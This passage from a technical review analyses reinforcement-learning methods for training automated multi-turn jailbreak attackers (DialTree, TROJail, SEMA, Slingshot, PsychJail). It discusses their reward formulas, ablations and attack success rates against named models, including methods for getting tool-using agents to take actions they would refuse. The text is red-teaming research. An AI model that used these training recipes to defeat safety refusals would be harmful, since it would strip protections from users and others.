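DialTree keeps GRPO's group comparison but generates the group as a tree of conversations. Given a goal, the attacker writes several first messages, and the target answers each one. The attacker then continues each conversation with several second messages, and the branching repeats up to the turn limit. Each path from the root to a leaf is a complete conversation.

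A path ends early if the judge finds a harmful reply. The procedure drops a branch if the attacker's output is malformed or if a classifier flags it as straying from the goal. Four branches per turn would give 1,024 paths after five turns, so the procedure also caps the number of open conversations and discards the surplus at random. Each surviving path gets a reward of 1 for success or 0 for failure.

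A shared history helps isolate the effect of a single message. Suppose two separate conversations have the same goal and both reach the third turn, but only the first succeeds. Its third message may have been better, or its first two turns may already have made success likely, and we can't tell which from the results. If both third messages continue the same two turns, the difference can only come from the messages themselves and from chance in the target's replies and the later turns.

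*Back to the Definition* (2026), a paper on training agents in general, derives this from the definition of an advantage, which is the value of an action minus the average value of the actions the agent might take in the same state. At the first turn, all conversations on a goal share a state, so GRPO's group average is the right kind of baseline. From the second turn on, each conversation is usually in its own state, so the group average mixes easy situations with hard ones. Sampling several actions from one history makes the estimate unbiased again. *Hierarchy-of-Groups Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) found that steps with both the same state and the same history are rare in ordinary training runs, so waiting for shared histories to occur by chance doesn't help much.

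DialTree uses only part of this benefit, because it doesn't compare each message just with its siblings. It computes one advantage per path, relative to all surviving paths for the goal. Even so, shared messages get better credit than they would in separate conversations. A message that lies on several paths takes part in several updates, which add up. If $k$ paths pass through a message and a share $q$ of them succeed, while the success rate of the whole group is $p$, the message's total advantage is

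$$\sum_{i} \hat{A}_i = \frac{k\,(q-p)}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

provided the paths are equally long, since GRPO divides each path's update by its length.

Suppose there are two first messages, A and B, with two continuations each, and only one of B's continuations succeeds. Then $p = 0.25$, the successful path has an advantage of 1.73, and the other three have −0.58 each. The advantages sum to 1.73 − 0.58 = 1.15 for B and −1.15 for A, so the update makes B more likely even though one of the conversations that began with it failed. If the four conversations had been separate, a good opening followed by a poor second message would have received only −0.58.

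Now suppose that both of B's continuations succeed and both of A's fail. B's second messages each get an advantage of +1, and A's each get −1. B's two messages get this credit although they did equally well and the credit may belong entirely to the opening. Comparing siblings would have given them zero. On average the extra credit doesn't favour one sibling over the other, but it makes the updates noisier. *Tree Search for LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which trains agents to use tools, computes advantages both within a tree and between trees, and reports better results than separate trajectories at a smaller sampling budget.

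The tree also needs fewer messages. With two branches per turn and five turns, it yields 32 conversations from 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 62 messages if none ends early, while 32 separate conversations would take 160. But all 32 conversations in the tree begin with one of only two openings, so it explores each opening more thoroughly but covers far fewer of them than separate conversations would.

### What branching and pruning contributed

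DialTree's attacker averaged an 81.5% success rate on HarmBench against twelve targets not used in its training, with five-turn conversations, one attempt per goal, and GPT-4o as the judge. Guo and colleagues used a smaller configuration for the ablations and mostly reported results for three targets.

| Variant | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 71.5 | 86.5 | 70.5 | 76.2 |
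| No branching, with pruning | 59.0 | 81.0 | 59.0 | 66.3 |
| No format pruning | 62.5 | 75.5 | 58.5 | 65.5 |
| No topic pruning | 61.5 | 83.0 | 63.5 | 69.3 |
| No format or topic pruning | 47.0 | 69.5 | 37.0 | 51.2 |
| Before reinforcement learning | 51.0 | 58.0 | 50.5 | 53.2 |

Branching adds 9.8 points on these targets. Across all ten targets where the paper makes this comparison, the average gain is about 8.5 points, with individual gains ranging from zero on Gemini 2.0 Flash to 16.5 on Grok-4.

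Pruning matters more. Without it, the average falls by 25 points, to slightly below the attacker's average before reinforcement learning. A tree without pruning is clearly worse than separate conversations with pruning, probably because a bad message does more damage in a tree, where every later branch inherits it. Removing one filter lowers the average by 10.7 or 6.8 points, depending on the filter. Removing both lowers it by more than the two drops combined, so each filter seems to catch some of what the other misses.

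Success rates vary from one training run to the next, so these gaps should be compared with that variation. Guo and colleagues repeated their training five times with different random seeds. On the five commercial targets, the standard deviation of the success rate ranged from 3.0 points for GPT-4.1-mini to 10.8 for Grok-4. A loss of 25 points is well outside that range. A gain of 9.8 points is less certain, though nine of the ten targets moved in the same direction, which supports it. Another ablation suggests that the results can be unstable. When the researchers raised the number of training goals from 200 to 500, success against GPT-4o dropped from 77.5% to 51%, and with 1,200 goals it was 59.5%. They suggest that the additional goals were less informative.

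Success also rose on all three targets as the limit on conversation length went from one turn to five, then dipped slightly at seven. The researchers hypothesize that a single reward at the end becomes too rare and too late a signal in long conversations, and they propose rewards for intermediate steps as future work. They did not test this, and the dip may also have come from a cap on the number of conversations. Two branches per turn give 32 paths after five turns and 128 after seven, and the main experiments kept at most 32 conversations per turn. If the same cap applied here, many branches of the seven-turn tree were removed at random, but none of the five-turn tree's were.

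### The attacker that forgot its format

Each output from DialTree's attacker must contain two marked parts, the private reasoning and the message for the target. The attacker had learned this format by imitation, and almost all its outputs were valid when reinforcement learning began. As training continued, the share of malformed outputs rose to over 70%.

If 70% of outputs were malformed, independently of one another, only about 0.2% (0.3⁵) of five-turn conversations would be free of errors. In the researchers' plots, within 40 training steps nearly all conversations contained a malformed turn, and the reward fell to almost zero.

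Guo and colleagues attribute the failure to how GRPO penalizes tokens. Early in training, about 60% of conversations had a negative advantage. GRPO lowers the probability of every token in such a conversation, including the markers that separate reasoning from message, even though the markers did not cause the attack to fail. Pruning probably made this worse, because it removes malformed branches before the update, so the attacker never gets a low score for leaving out a marker.

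The fix excludes the markers from the update whenever a conversation has a negative advantage, which kept the share of conversations with a malformed turn below 50% for most of training. When the researchers excluded the markers from every update, nearly all conversations still became malformed after about 60 steps, so penalizing the markers can't be the whole cause. Updates on other tokens change the same parameters, and the attacker apparently needs successful conversations to keep reinforcing the format.

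### Value function or group comparison

The hierarchical attacker and DialTree stand for two general ways of estimating an advantage. With a critic, the usual method is generalized advantage estimation, which *SeeUPO* (2026) writes as

$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}, \qquad \delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

Here $\delta_t$ is the surprise at turn $t$, or how much better things look after the turn than the critic expected. The setting $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, controls how many later surprises count.

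Suppose a three-turn conversation receives a reward of 1, given only at the end. The critic estimates its value at 0.2 before the first turn, 0.5 before the second and 0.4 before the third. With $\gamma = 1$, the surprises are 0.3, −0.1 and 0.6. If $\lambda = 0$, the advantages equal these surprises, so the second message gets a negative advantage even though the conversation succeeded. If $\lambda = 1$, each advantage is the final reward minus the critic's estimate before that turn, which gives 0.8, 0.5 and 0.6. GRPO would give all three messages the same advantage.

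The critic's finer credit is only as accurate as its estimates. If it consistently overrates a certain kind of conversation, the attacker will steer towards it, and more data of the same kind won't average out the error. Lowering $\lambda$ increases this bias. *Darwin Mobile Agent* (2026), a study of agents that operate phones, reports that the critic is often the main source of instability in multi-turn training, because rare rewards and long tasks make training rely heavily on bootstrapping. In its experiments, starting the critic from a well-chosen value was enough to prevent collapse. When a crash cut a task short, assigning zero value to the rest worked better than using the critic's estimate.

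Group comparison avoids that source of bias but has others. *SeeUPO* points out that dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, biases the estimate. According to *EVPO* (2026), group-relative estimates also systematically underestimate the advantage on hard prompts and overestimate it on easy ones. In red teaming, testers often most want to learn about the hard goals.

Noise is the greater weakness of group comparison in long conversations. The credit each message gets depends partly on chance in every other turn, so noise grows with the number of turns. *EVPO* notes that some multi-turn training frameworks brought back the critic for this reason. Branching removes the noise of earlier turns from a comparison between siblings but leaves small groups. If each of two siblings succeeds with probability 0.3, they get the same result 58% of the time, and comparing them then gives no signal.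 *Progress- and Reliability-Oriented Group Policy Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured a similar problem in agents that did not branch deliberately. Comparing only steps with the same history gave no signal for 33.7% of the steps in a simulated shopping task and 44.5% in a simulated household task.

A critic takes up memory and has to be trained, while a group requires several conversations per goal. Belaire and colleagues reduced the memory and training needed by building both critics and both policies on one frozen language model, with small trainable parts for each. DialTree's conversations share turns, so a group requires less generation. Trees can also be grown from finished conversations. *Tree-Aware Posterior Distillation for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calculates that a continuation from a random point requires about half as much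 generation as a full run. Four full runs with six such continuations each therefore require about as much generation as 16 full runs, but yield 28 results. For a red team that pays for each reply from a commercial target, the number of replies may matter more than memory.

Research outside red teaming has not settled on either critics or group comparison. Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, found that standard ways of training a critic were often unstable, but their improved version matched or beat group comparison in mathematics while sampling one answer per question. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) compared the two methods on control tasks, mathematics and long tasks in a computer terminal, and found that critics help most when batches are small. Larger batches average out noise but not bias, so the better method can depend on batch size.

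The two attackers' results can't be compared, because their tests used different judges and turn limits and differed in many other ways. Both papers also ran MTSA's attacker against GPT-4o on HarmBench goals. Belaire and colleagues report that it succeeded on 31.5% of the goals in up to 30 turns, while Guo and colleagues report 66.5% in five turns.

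## December 2025: rewarding the last reply and the steps towards it

The hierarchical attacker received a reward at every turn, while DialTree's attacker received one for the whole conversation. Xiong and colleagues trained their attacker with and without intermediate rewards, so their results show how much these rewards add. They published the method as RL-MTJail in December 2025 and renamed it TROJail a month later. The paper appeared under the new name in July 2026 at ACL, a leading computational linguistics conference.

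### One reward at the end

In the simplest version, the attacker's only reward is the judge's harm score for the last reply, a number between 0 and 1:

$$r_o(\tau_i) = r(x_0,\, y_{i,|\tau_i|})$$

Here $\tau_i$ is the $i$-th conversation on a goal and $|\tau_i|$ is its number of turns. The last reply is either the successful one or the reply at the turn limit. The training algorithm is standard GRPO.

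A reward this rare is called sparse. When scores are 0 or 1, GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every conversation fails, so the attacker learns least about the hardest goals. If each conversation has a 5% chance of success, all eight conversations in a group fail 66% of the time (0.95⁸). If the chance is 1%, they all fail 92% of the time.

One remedy is to give failed attempts partial credit. *Empowering Multi-Turn Tool-Integrated Agentic Reasoning with Group Turn Policy Optimization* (2025), a paper on agents that write code, scores a failed attempt by its similarity to the successful attempts in its group. If every attempt in the group fails, none gets partial credit.

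TROJail's graded score provides a training signal unless all the scores tie, but that signal can be misleading. Suppose four failed conversations score 0.05, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01. The mean is 0.02 and the standard deviation is 0.0173, so the advantages are 1.73 for the best failure and −0.58 for the others. One success and three complete failures would produce the same advantages. Dividing by the standard deviation makes a difference of 0.04, which may be noise in the judge, count as much as the difference between success and failure.

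A conversation's success also doesn't show which messages helped. Xiong and colleagues give this as their main reason for adding intermediate rewards. They ran two preliminary studies to decide what to reward.

### What helpful turns have in common

The first study tested how adding one message affects the rest of a conversation. The researchers took messages from conversations by ActorAttack, an untrained multi-turn method, and sorted them into six levels. Five levels grouped messages by the harm score of the reply, from 0 to 0.9, and the sixth held messages the target had refused to answer. The researchers then inserted a message from one level at the start or in the middle of each of 50 other conversations, left the attacker's other messages unchanged, and replayed the conversation against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

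The average harm score of the conversations rose with the level of the inserted message until the sixth level, where it dropped sharply. Xiong and colleagues infer that moderately harmful turns prepare the target for worse ones, while "over-harmful" messages activate its safeguards.

The researchers inserted the messages themselves, so this is better evidence of cause than a comparison of ordinary conversations would be. But refusal defines the top level, so the study shows damage from refused messages, which may not be the most harmful ones. It may also overstate the damage, because the remaining messages were fixed in advance, whereas a closed-loop attacker can read a refusal and change its approach.

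The second study tracked how similar each reply was to the goal in conversations with Siren's attacker, across four targets and three sets of goals. An encoder model turned the goal and the reply into vectors, which are lists of numbers. The similarity score was the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is higher when the texts are closer in meaning.

This similarity rose from turn to turn in successful conversations and often fell early in failed ones. Some of this difference is expected, because a reply that fulfils the goal has to be about the goal, and a refusal usually contains little of the requested content. The study therefore doesn't show that moving an early reply closer to the goal makes success more likely.

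### Two process rewards

The first process reward is the harm score of the current reply, replaced by zero if the target refuses:

$$r_{h_1}(x_t) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the target refuses}\\ r(x_0, y_t) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The abstract of the ACL version, *TROJail* (2026), describes this as a penalty for overly harmful messages. But a refusal doesn't get a negative score, and its score acts as a penalty only when the algorithm compares it with better-scoring turns. A judge would probably score most refusals close to zero anyway, so $r_{h_1}$ is mostly an ordinary reward for the harmfulness of the next reply.

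Xiong and colleagues said earlier methods pursued this quantity too greedily. But TROJail adds up the rewards of later turns, so it would still favour opening B in the earlier example unless it discounted later rewards heavily.

The second process reward is the similarity between the reply and the goal, weighted by the position of the turn:

$$r_{h_2}(x_t) = \frac{t}{|\tau|}\,\text{sim}(x_0, y_t)$$

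In a five-turn conversation, a similarity of 0.5 earns a reward of 0.1 at the first turn and 0.5 at the last. The aim was to encourage steady progress, but the formula rewards the level of similarity rather than its growth. Five replies with a constant similarity of 0.6 earn 1.8 in total, while five that rise from 0.1 to 0.5 in equal steps earn 1.1.

The algorithm adds the two rewards to get $r_h$, standardizes the sum against the group, and adds up the results from the current turn to the end:

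$$\hat{A}^{h}_{i,t} = \sum_{s=t}^{|\tau_i|} \gamma^{\,s-t}\;\frac{r_h(x_{i,s}) - \text{mean}(r_h)}{\text{std}(r_h)}, \qquad \hat{A}_{i,t} = \hat{A}^{o}_{i} + \lambda\,\hat{A}^{h}_{i,t}$$

The outcome advantage $\hat{A}^{o}_i$ is the same for every message in a conversation, while the process advantage $\hat{A}^{h}_{i,t}$ varies from turn to turn. The constant $\lambda$ sets the weight of the process part. The last reply's harm score enters both parts, so the attacker gets credit for it twice. (The full objective also includes the usual clipping and Kullback–Leibler penalty, and an entropy term that keeps the attacker's choices varied.)

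Suppose two conversations have the same outcome advantage of −0.58, $\lambda$ is 0.5, and their opening messages have process advantages of 1.4 and −0.6. The openings' total advantages are then 0.12 and −0.88. The update makes the first opening slightly more likely, even though its conversation failed, and makes the second much less likely.

### Results by target

Xiong and colleagues trained a small attacker on goals from AdvBench and tested it on 200 goals from HarmBench, 288 from StrongREJECT and 55 from JailbreakBench. They had removed the StrongREJECT and JailbreakBench goals that overlapped with the training set. They used a classifier released with HarmBench as the judge and measured ASR@3.

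They also tried a learned process reward, in which a separate model is trained only on final outcomes to score partial conversations. The table shows the average success rate over the three sets, in percent. The last column shows the difference between the full method and the outcome reward alone.

| Target | MTSA | Outcome reward only | Outcome and learned process reward | Full method | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
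| Llama-3.1-8B | 58.30 | 79.24 | 71.13 | 80.61 | 1.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 81.43 | 92.09 | 93.11 | 92.26 | 0.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 42.05 | 65.39 | 76.75 | 77.75 | 12.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 87.46 | 89.00 | 93.71 | 94.28 | 5.3 |
| Average | 67.31 | 81.43 | 83.68 | 86.23 | 4.8 |

The largest gain, 14.1 points, is from MTSA to the outcome reward alone. Xiong and colleagues attribute it to training on whole conversations, but the two attackers differ in other ways too. MTSA's attacker learned from preference pairs that its designers had already chosen by how the conversations ended, while TROJail's learned from new conversations scored by the same classifier that judged the test. The lead over MTSA on HarmBench goals against Llama persisted when GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro judged the replies, so it isn't just a product of that classifier. The ablation doesn't include an attacker trained by the same algorithm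 on immediate replies alone, which the researchers would have needed to test the criticism of short-sightedness directly.

The process rewards add 4.8 points on average. Almost two thirds of that comes from Gemma, and the average gain on the other three targets is 2.3 points. Against Qwen, the outcome reward alone already succeeded on 92% of goals, which left little room to improve, and the full method did slightly worse on the HarmBench goals (92.00% compared with 94.17%). Success against Llama had much more room to improve but rose by only 1.4 points. DialTree's success rates had a standard deviation of at least 3 points across training runs. If TROJail's vary as much, the gains on Llama and Qwen are indistinguishable from zero.

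The hand-designed rewards beat the learned one by 2.6 points on average, and nearly all of this lead comes from Llama. On Llama, the success rate with the learned reward was 8.1 points lower than with the outcome reward alone. On the other three targets, the two kinds of process reward came within about a point of each other. Xiong and colleagues attribute their method's lead to its use of jailbreak-specific patterns, which the learned reward can capture only through outcomes. The results for Gemma and Mistral suggest that outcomes often provide enough information for this.

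An ablation on Gemma separates the two rewards:

| Rewards used | HarmBench | StrongREJECT | JailbreakBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 70.17 | 62.96 | 63.03 | 65.39 |
| Outcome and harm of each reply ($r_{h_1}$) | 82.50 | 76.74 | 67.27 | 75.50 |
| Outcome and similarity to the goal ($r_{h_2}$) | 74.50 | 67.71 | 69.09 | 70.43 |
| All three | 83.83 | 77.31 | 72.12 | 77.75 |

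The harm reward alone adds 10.1 points, and the similarity reward alone adds 5.0. Adding the similarity reward to the harm reward brings only 2.3 more points, so their effects overlap. The researchers ran this ablation on the target where process rewards helped most, so the sizes of these effects probably don't carry over to other targets.

On Llama, the process reward can help or hurt, depending on how the algorithm measures similarity. The average success rate was 79.2% with the outcome reward alone. Adding the process reward raised it to 83.7% and 84.1% with two other encoders, but replacing the cosine with an unnormalized dot product, which also depends on the lengths of the vectors, lowered it to 71.3%.

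Xiong and colleagues also varied the turn limit at test time, allowing one attempt per goal. Success against Mistral and Qwen levelled off within about four turns, while success against Llama rose more gradually. The attacker kept improving in conversations longer than those it had trained on.

They then ranked goals by difficulty, measured by how many of eight other methods had failed on them. Success fell steeply with difficulty for those methods and more gently for TROJail. This way of measuring difficulty favours TROJail, because the other methods all have a success rate of zero on any goal that all eight fail on. The researchers also found that TROJail took more turns on harder goals and interpreted this as adaptation. But a conversation continues until it succeeds or reaches the turn limit, so an attacker that succeeds less readily on harder goals would take more turns even without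 adapting.

### Potential-based reward shaping

Researchers call extra rewards that make learning easier reward shaping, and they have long known that such rewards can backfire. An agent that earns something for every step towards its destination, and loses nothing for steps away from it, can learn to move in a loop and collect the reward again and again. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a way to add rewards without this danger. It gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and adds the following reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$:

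$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

They proved that this addition leaves the best policy unchanged, whatever the potential. The reason is that each turn subtracts the potential that the turn before it added. Over a conversation of $T$ turns, everything cancels except the two ends:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{\,t-1}F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma^{\,T}\Phi(s_{T+1}) - \Phi(s_1)$$

The starting potential $\Phi(s_1)$ depends only on the goal, so it is the same for every policy, but the final potential depends on where the attacker steers the conversation. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that the standard way to keep the guarantee in tasks that end is to set the potential to zero in every final state.

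With $\gamma = 1$, a three-turn conversation whose states have potentials 0.2, 0.5 and 0.4, then 0 at the end, gets added rewards of 0.3, −0.1 and −0.4, which sum to −0.2. A conversation with potentials 0.2, 0.1, 0.8 and 0 gets −0.1, 0.7 and −0.8, which also sum to −0.2. The additions reward different turns, but they don't change which conversation has the higher total reward. If the potential is the critic's value estimate, the ordinary reward plus $F$ equals the critic's temporal-difference error, which is $\delta_t$ in generalized advantage estimation.

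The theorem's converse is that any other kind of added reward may change the best policy unless more is known about the task.

### Whether TROJail's rewards qualify

TROJail's process rewards are not potential-based. With $\gamma = 1$, potential-based rewards must add up to the same total in every conversation with the same goal. But in TROJail, if two conversations end with the same reply, and the earlier replies score 0.6 in one and 0.1 in the other, the first earns more in total because no later turn cancels the difference.

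The similarity reward also depends on the conversation's final length, which is unknown when the attacker writes its message. The unequal totals break the guarantee, but this dependence alone does not necessarily break it, since *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) extends the theory to potentials that depend on more than the current state.

The most direct risk is that a bonus repeated at every step can favour longer attempts or a delayed ending, as *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns. If every reply has similarity $c$ to the goal, TROJail's similarity reward adds up to $c(|\tau|+1)/2$ over $|\tau|$ turns, which is $1.5c$ for two turns and $3c$ for five.

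The harm reward can have the same effect. Suppose the threshold for success is 0.9. In conversation A, the replies score 0.5 and 0.95, so the attack succeeds after two turns. In conversation B, five replies all score 0.85, so the attack never succeeds. If the algorithm added the harm rewards to the outcome with weight $\lambda$, A's total would be $0.95 + 1.45\lambda$ and B's would be $0.85 + 4.25\lambda$. B would therefore receive more reward than A for any $\lambda$ above 0.036, despite failing.

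Standardization makes this much less likely, because turns below the group's average now count against a conversation. If A and B were the whole group, and the algorithm standardized all seven turns together, B's opening would get the larger advantage only if $\lambda$ exceeded about 0.74, well above the weight Xiong and colleagues used. When the outcome scores tie, the process rewards alone determine the update.

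Without the guarantee, only experiments can show whether the rewards help or distort. The success rates in the main results can't show whether the attacker learned to prolong conversations, because a success on turn five counts as much as one on turn two. Success rates level off within four turns against Mistral and Qwen, which is indirect evidence that the attacker didn't learn to delay, at least against those targets. The poor result with the dot product is more worrying, because without potential-based shaping a bad similarity measure can change which policy is best as well as slow learning. However, training stops long before the attacker reaches the best policy, so the result could reflect either effect.

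Meeting the condition strictly would have defeated much of the purpose of the process rewards. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) points out that if only success earns a reward and final states have zero potential, all failed attempts have the same return. The same holds for single messages, because the discounted additions from turn $t$ to the end sum to $-\Phi(s_t)$, which is fixed before the attacker writes its message. A strict version of TROJail would therefore give the same score to two messages that continue the same conversation and both lead to complete failure. To avoid this problem, the 2023 paper accepts a weaker guarantee in return for faster learning.

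Another option is to credit each step for its own change in potential instead of summing the changes to the end. *PGPO* (2026), a paper on training agents for multi-turn tasks, estimates potentials from groups of attempts that share a state and bases each step's credit on the change. In a jailbreak conversation, a message that raised the potential from 0.3 to 0.5 would get credit for the 0.2 increase even if the attack later failed. Later subtractions would no longer cancel that credit, so the 1999 theorem's guarantee would not cover this method either.

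## February to October 2026: does the attacker need to read the replies?

TROJail's attacker, like most before it, is closed-loop, meaning it reads each reply before writing the next message. In February 2026, Feng and colleagues argued that this makes training harder than necessary. Their attacker, SEMA, writes all its messages before the conversation starts. The work appeared at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. By October, much of the same group had built a closed-loop successor.

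In principle, a closed-loop attacker, which reads the replies, can do at least as well as the best fixed script, because it can ignore the replies and send that script. How much better it can do depends on how predictable the target is. Suppose the target's first reply is open half the time and evasive half the time. Follow-up C succeeds 80% of the time after an open reply and 20% after an evasive one, while follow-up D succeeds 30% and 60% of the time. A script that always ends with C succeeds 50% of the time, and one that always ends with D succeeds 45%. An attacker that picks C after an open reply and D after an evasive one succeeds 70% of the time. If the first reply were always open, the script ending with C would do as well as any closed-loop attacker.

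The dispute is therefore about training. An attacker that reads the replies has to learn how to use them, and with a limited training budget it may end up worse than one that only has to learn a good script.

### A script as a single action

In the earlier example, ten candidate messages per turn gave 100,000 five-turn scripts. If the target could answer each message in only three ways, there would be $30^5$, or 24.3 million, possible conversations. A closed-loop attacker must learn what to do in the many situations that arise, while an open-loop attacker only has to learn which scripts score well on average.

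Scripts also suit GRPO's group average, because all scripts for a goal start from the same state. Feng and colleagues expected them to reduce interaction overhead too. During training, scripts mostly speed up the attacker, which can write many in one batch without waiting for replies. The target still has to answer every message, because the reward depends on its last reply.

Their other argument concerns intent drift, in which a conversation moves from the original goal towards something harmless or irrelevant. For example, a conversation may begin with a request for harmful instructions and end with a discussion of the ethics of the subject, so the attack fails even though the target never refuses. Feng and colleagues say that a small shift can help an attack by lowering the target's defences. But they argue that closed-loop attackers are especially prone to large shifts, because a mild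 deflection in an early reply influences the messages that follow.

### A reward that counters drift

SEMA's reward is based on the last reply, $y_T$, which a language model scores in three ways:

$$R = \tfrac{1}{2}\,A(y_T, x_0)\,\big[H(y_T) + D(y_T)\big]$$

Here $A$ is intent alignment, or how well the reply answers the original goal $x_0$. $H$ is compliance risk, or how harmful or illegal the content is, and $D$ is the level of detail. Each score lies between 0 and 1, and so does the reward. Three made-up replies show the effect of multiplying by $A$ instead of averaging the three scores:

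| Last reply | $A$ | $H$ | $D$ | Reward | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fulfils the goal | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| Harmful, but about something else | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.63 |
| Related to the goal, detailed and harmless | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.53 |

The multiplication removes most of the reward for a reply on another subject. It is less effective against the third kind of reply, because $H$ and $D$ are added and detail can make up for a lack of harm. The formula therefore relies on the judge to give harmless answers a low alignment score. The attacker also gets a separate reward for producing a script that a program can split into messages.

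In an ablation with a 3-billion-parameter attacker, removing the alignment term lowered the average success rate on AdvBench from 67.5% to 50.4%, while the target refused less often. In another run, the researchers rewarded the attacker whenever the target didn't refuse. The attacker learned to ask harmless questions, which the target never refused, and its success rate was zero.

### What SEMA was compared with

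SEMA's main version averaged a success rate of 80.1% on AdvBench and 75.0% on HarmBench against three targets, with one attempt per goal. HarmBench is the better test because most of the AdvBench goals were also training goals. The 75.0% comes from HarmBench's own classifier. Under a stricter judge based on GPT-4o-mini, the same attacker averaged 48.7%.

Feng and colleagues also trained two attackers from the same starting model without continuous reinforcement learning. One learned to imitate successful scripts and the other learned from preference pairs, each over three rounds. They averaged 24.6% and 26.8% on HarmBench. All three attackers write scripts, so the comparison is good evidence for the training method but doesn't show whether reading replies helps.

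SEMA beat all the closed-loop methods by a wide margin, but those methods used untrained attackers and couldn't react to the target they were tested on. The researchers had most of the methods talk to GPT-4.1-mini (X-Teaming talked to GPT-4o), then sent the attacker's messages to the test targets as fixed scripts.

The later SEMA-Auto paper, in which the group ran the same methods live, gives some idea of how much this lowered success rates. Against Llama-3.1-8B on HarmBench, the success rate of FITD, which escalates in small steps, rose from 23.9% to 45.9%. GOAT, another untrained method, barely changed (4.4% and 5.0%). Both methods used the same attacker model in both papers. But FITD's rate also rose from 18.2% to 35.8% against GPT-4.1-mini, the model it had originally conversed with, so other differences between the experiments probably contributed.

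The evidence that drift comes from reading replies is also mixed. The clearest case of drift was ActorAttack against GPT-oss-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. The target gave no recognizable refusal on 91.7% of HarmBench goals, but the strict judge counted only 3.2% as successes. Feng and colleagues had switched off the part of ActorAttack that adapts to replies, so this drift came from a plan written in advance.

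The researchers tried limits of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 10 turns during training, and success against one target peaked at seven. They suspect that their 3-billion-parameter attacker was too weak to write ten good messages. The amount of text followed the same pattern as the success rate, so some of the benefit may have come from more text rather than more turns.

Larger attackers did somewhat better, with the HarmBench average rising from 73.1% at 3 billion parameters to 77.1% at 14 billion. Training against a stronger target seemed to matter more, adding 18.7 points for the smallest attacker. But those runs also used groups more than three times as large, which gave the attacker more attempts at each goal to learn from.

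### Slingshot: one forbidden action

Other evidence from February suggested that attackers that can read replies may make little use of them. In *David vs. Goliath*, Nellessen and Kachman (2026) trained an attacker called Slingshot to talk to an "operator", a language model with tools for tasks such as banking and email in a simulated environment. Slingshot has no tools and must get the operator to take an action it would normally refuse.

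An attack succeeds if the operator makes the required tool calls with the right arguments. A program can check this in the environment's records, without a judge. On a held-out set of extremely difficult tasks, Slingshot succeeded 67.0% of the time against a 32-billion-parameter operator, compared with 1.7% for the baseline. On solved tasks, the expected number of attempts before the first success fell from 52.3 to 1.3.

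Slingshot can converse over several turns, and it reads the operator's replies and shortened tool outputs. But training tended to produce short messages phrased like instructions rather than gradual persuasion. Nellessen and Kachman observe that the best manipulation often depends on a single turn.

The reward may have encouraged this:

$$R = p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,(S + J)$$

$S$ is 1 if the environment confirms the action and 0 otherwise. $J$ is a judge's score, between 0 and 1, for how coherent the attacker's strategy is, so training still uses a judge. Without $J$, success on the difficult tasks was 58.5%. The other factors reduce the reward if the operator ends the conversation ($p_1$), if the judge finds a refusal in the transcript ($p_2$, which halves the reward), or if the attacker writes gibberish ($p_3$).

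An attacker that meets a refusal, changes its approach and succeeds with a coherence score of 0.5 earns (1 + 0.5) × 0.5 = 0.75. An attacker that fails without being refused but has a coherence score of 0.8 earns 0.8. Recovering from a refusal is one of the main things an attacker can do by reading replies, yet it can earn less than failing without being refused. Each extra turn also gives the operator another chance to refuse. This reward therefore encourages the attacker to try to succeed at once, even if a longer conversation would also work.

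The finding may also not carry over to harmful text for other reasons. A tool call either happens or doesn't, so the attacker needs only one lapse by the operator. A harmful answer has to be relevant and detailed, and an attacker may need several turns to get the missing parts. An operator also has to act on messages from outsiders to do its job, which may make it receptive to plain instructions. Nellessen and Kachman cite earlier evidence that refusals learned in chatbot training don't reliably carry over to agents. A chatbot's safety training best covers direct requests for harmful content.

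### PsychJail: reading as a separate step

Unlike SEMA, *PsychJail*, from August 2026, makes reading the replies part of every turn. The attacker first writes an analysis of how the target interpreted the previous tactic, then picks one of 40 persuasion techniques from social psychology and writes the message. The design draws on the Persuasion Knowledge Model, a 1994 theory that people notice attempts to persuade them and reinterpret what they are told, so a persuader has to adapt.

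The attacker gets credit for success only if it wrote a well-formed analysis at every turn, and it gets more credit for early successes. If the best reply in a four-turn conversation scores 0.9 but one of the analyses is malformed, the attacker gets no credit for that score.

This rule makes the attacker write something about each reply, but a well-formed analysis can still be wrong. The attacker could fill it with stock phrases and choose its tactic on other grounds. Two further judges confirmed that the messages used the tactics the attacker had named, but this doesn't show that the attacker based those tactics on the replies.

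The researchers report that their attacker succeeded 87.3% of the time on average across four targets, more often than any method they compared it with. They credit the rule about analyses, the extra weight on early success and a preparatory training stage. All three could help even if the attacker made little use of the target's replies. Training the same attacker with the replies hidden would directly test how much the replies matter.

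The four targets also differed in which kinds of persuasion worked on them. One was most susceptible to reasoning, another to credibility and a third to narrative, while the fourth was susceptible to many tactics. The researchers treat these "psychological profiles" as a conjecture. If the differences are real, an attacker should adapt to its target, but it could do so by training against that target and then sending scripts without reading the replies. Reading replies is more useful when the attacker doesn't know which model it is facing.

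### SEMA-Auto: learning when to stop

In October, *SEMA-Auto* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) pointed out that a script can't change course after a message goes badly or stop once the attack has succeeded. Any messages after that waste replies and may push the target back to refusing.

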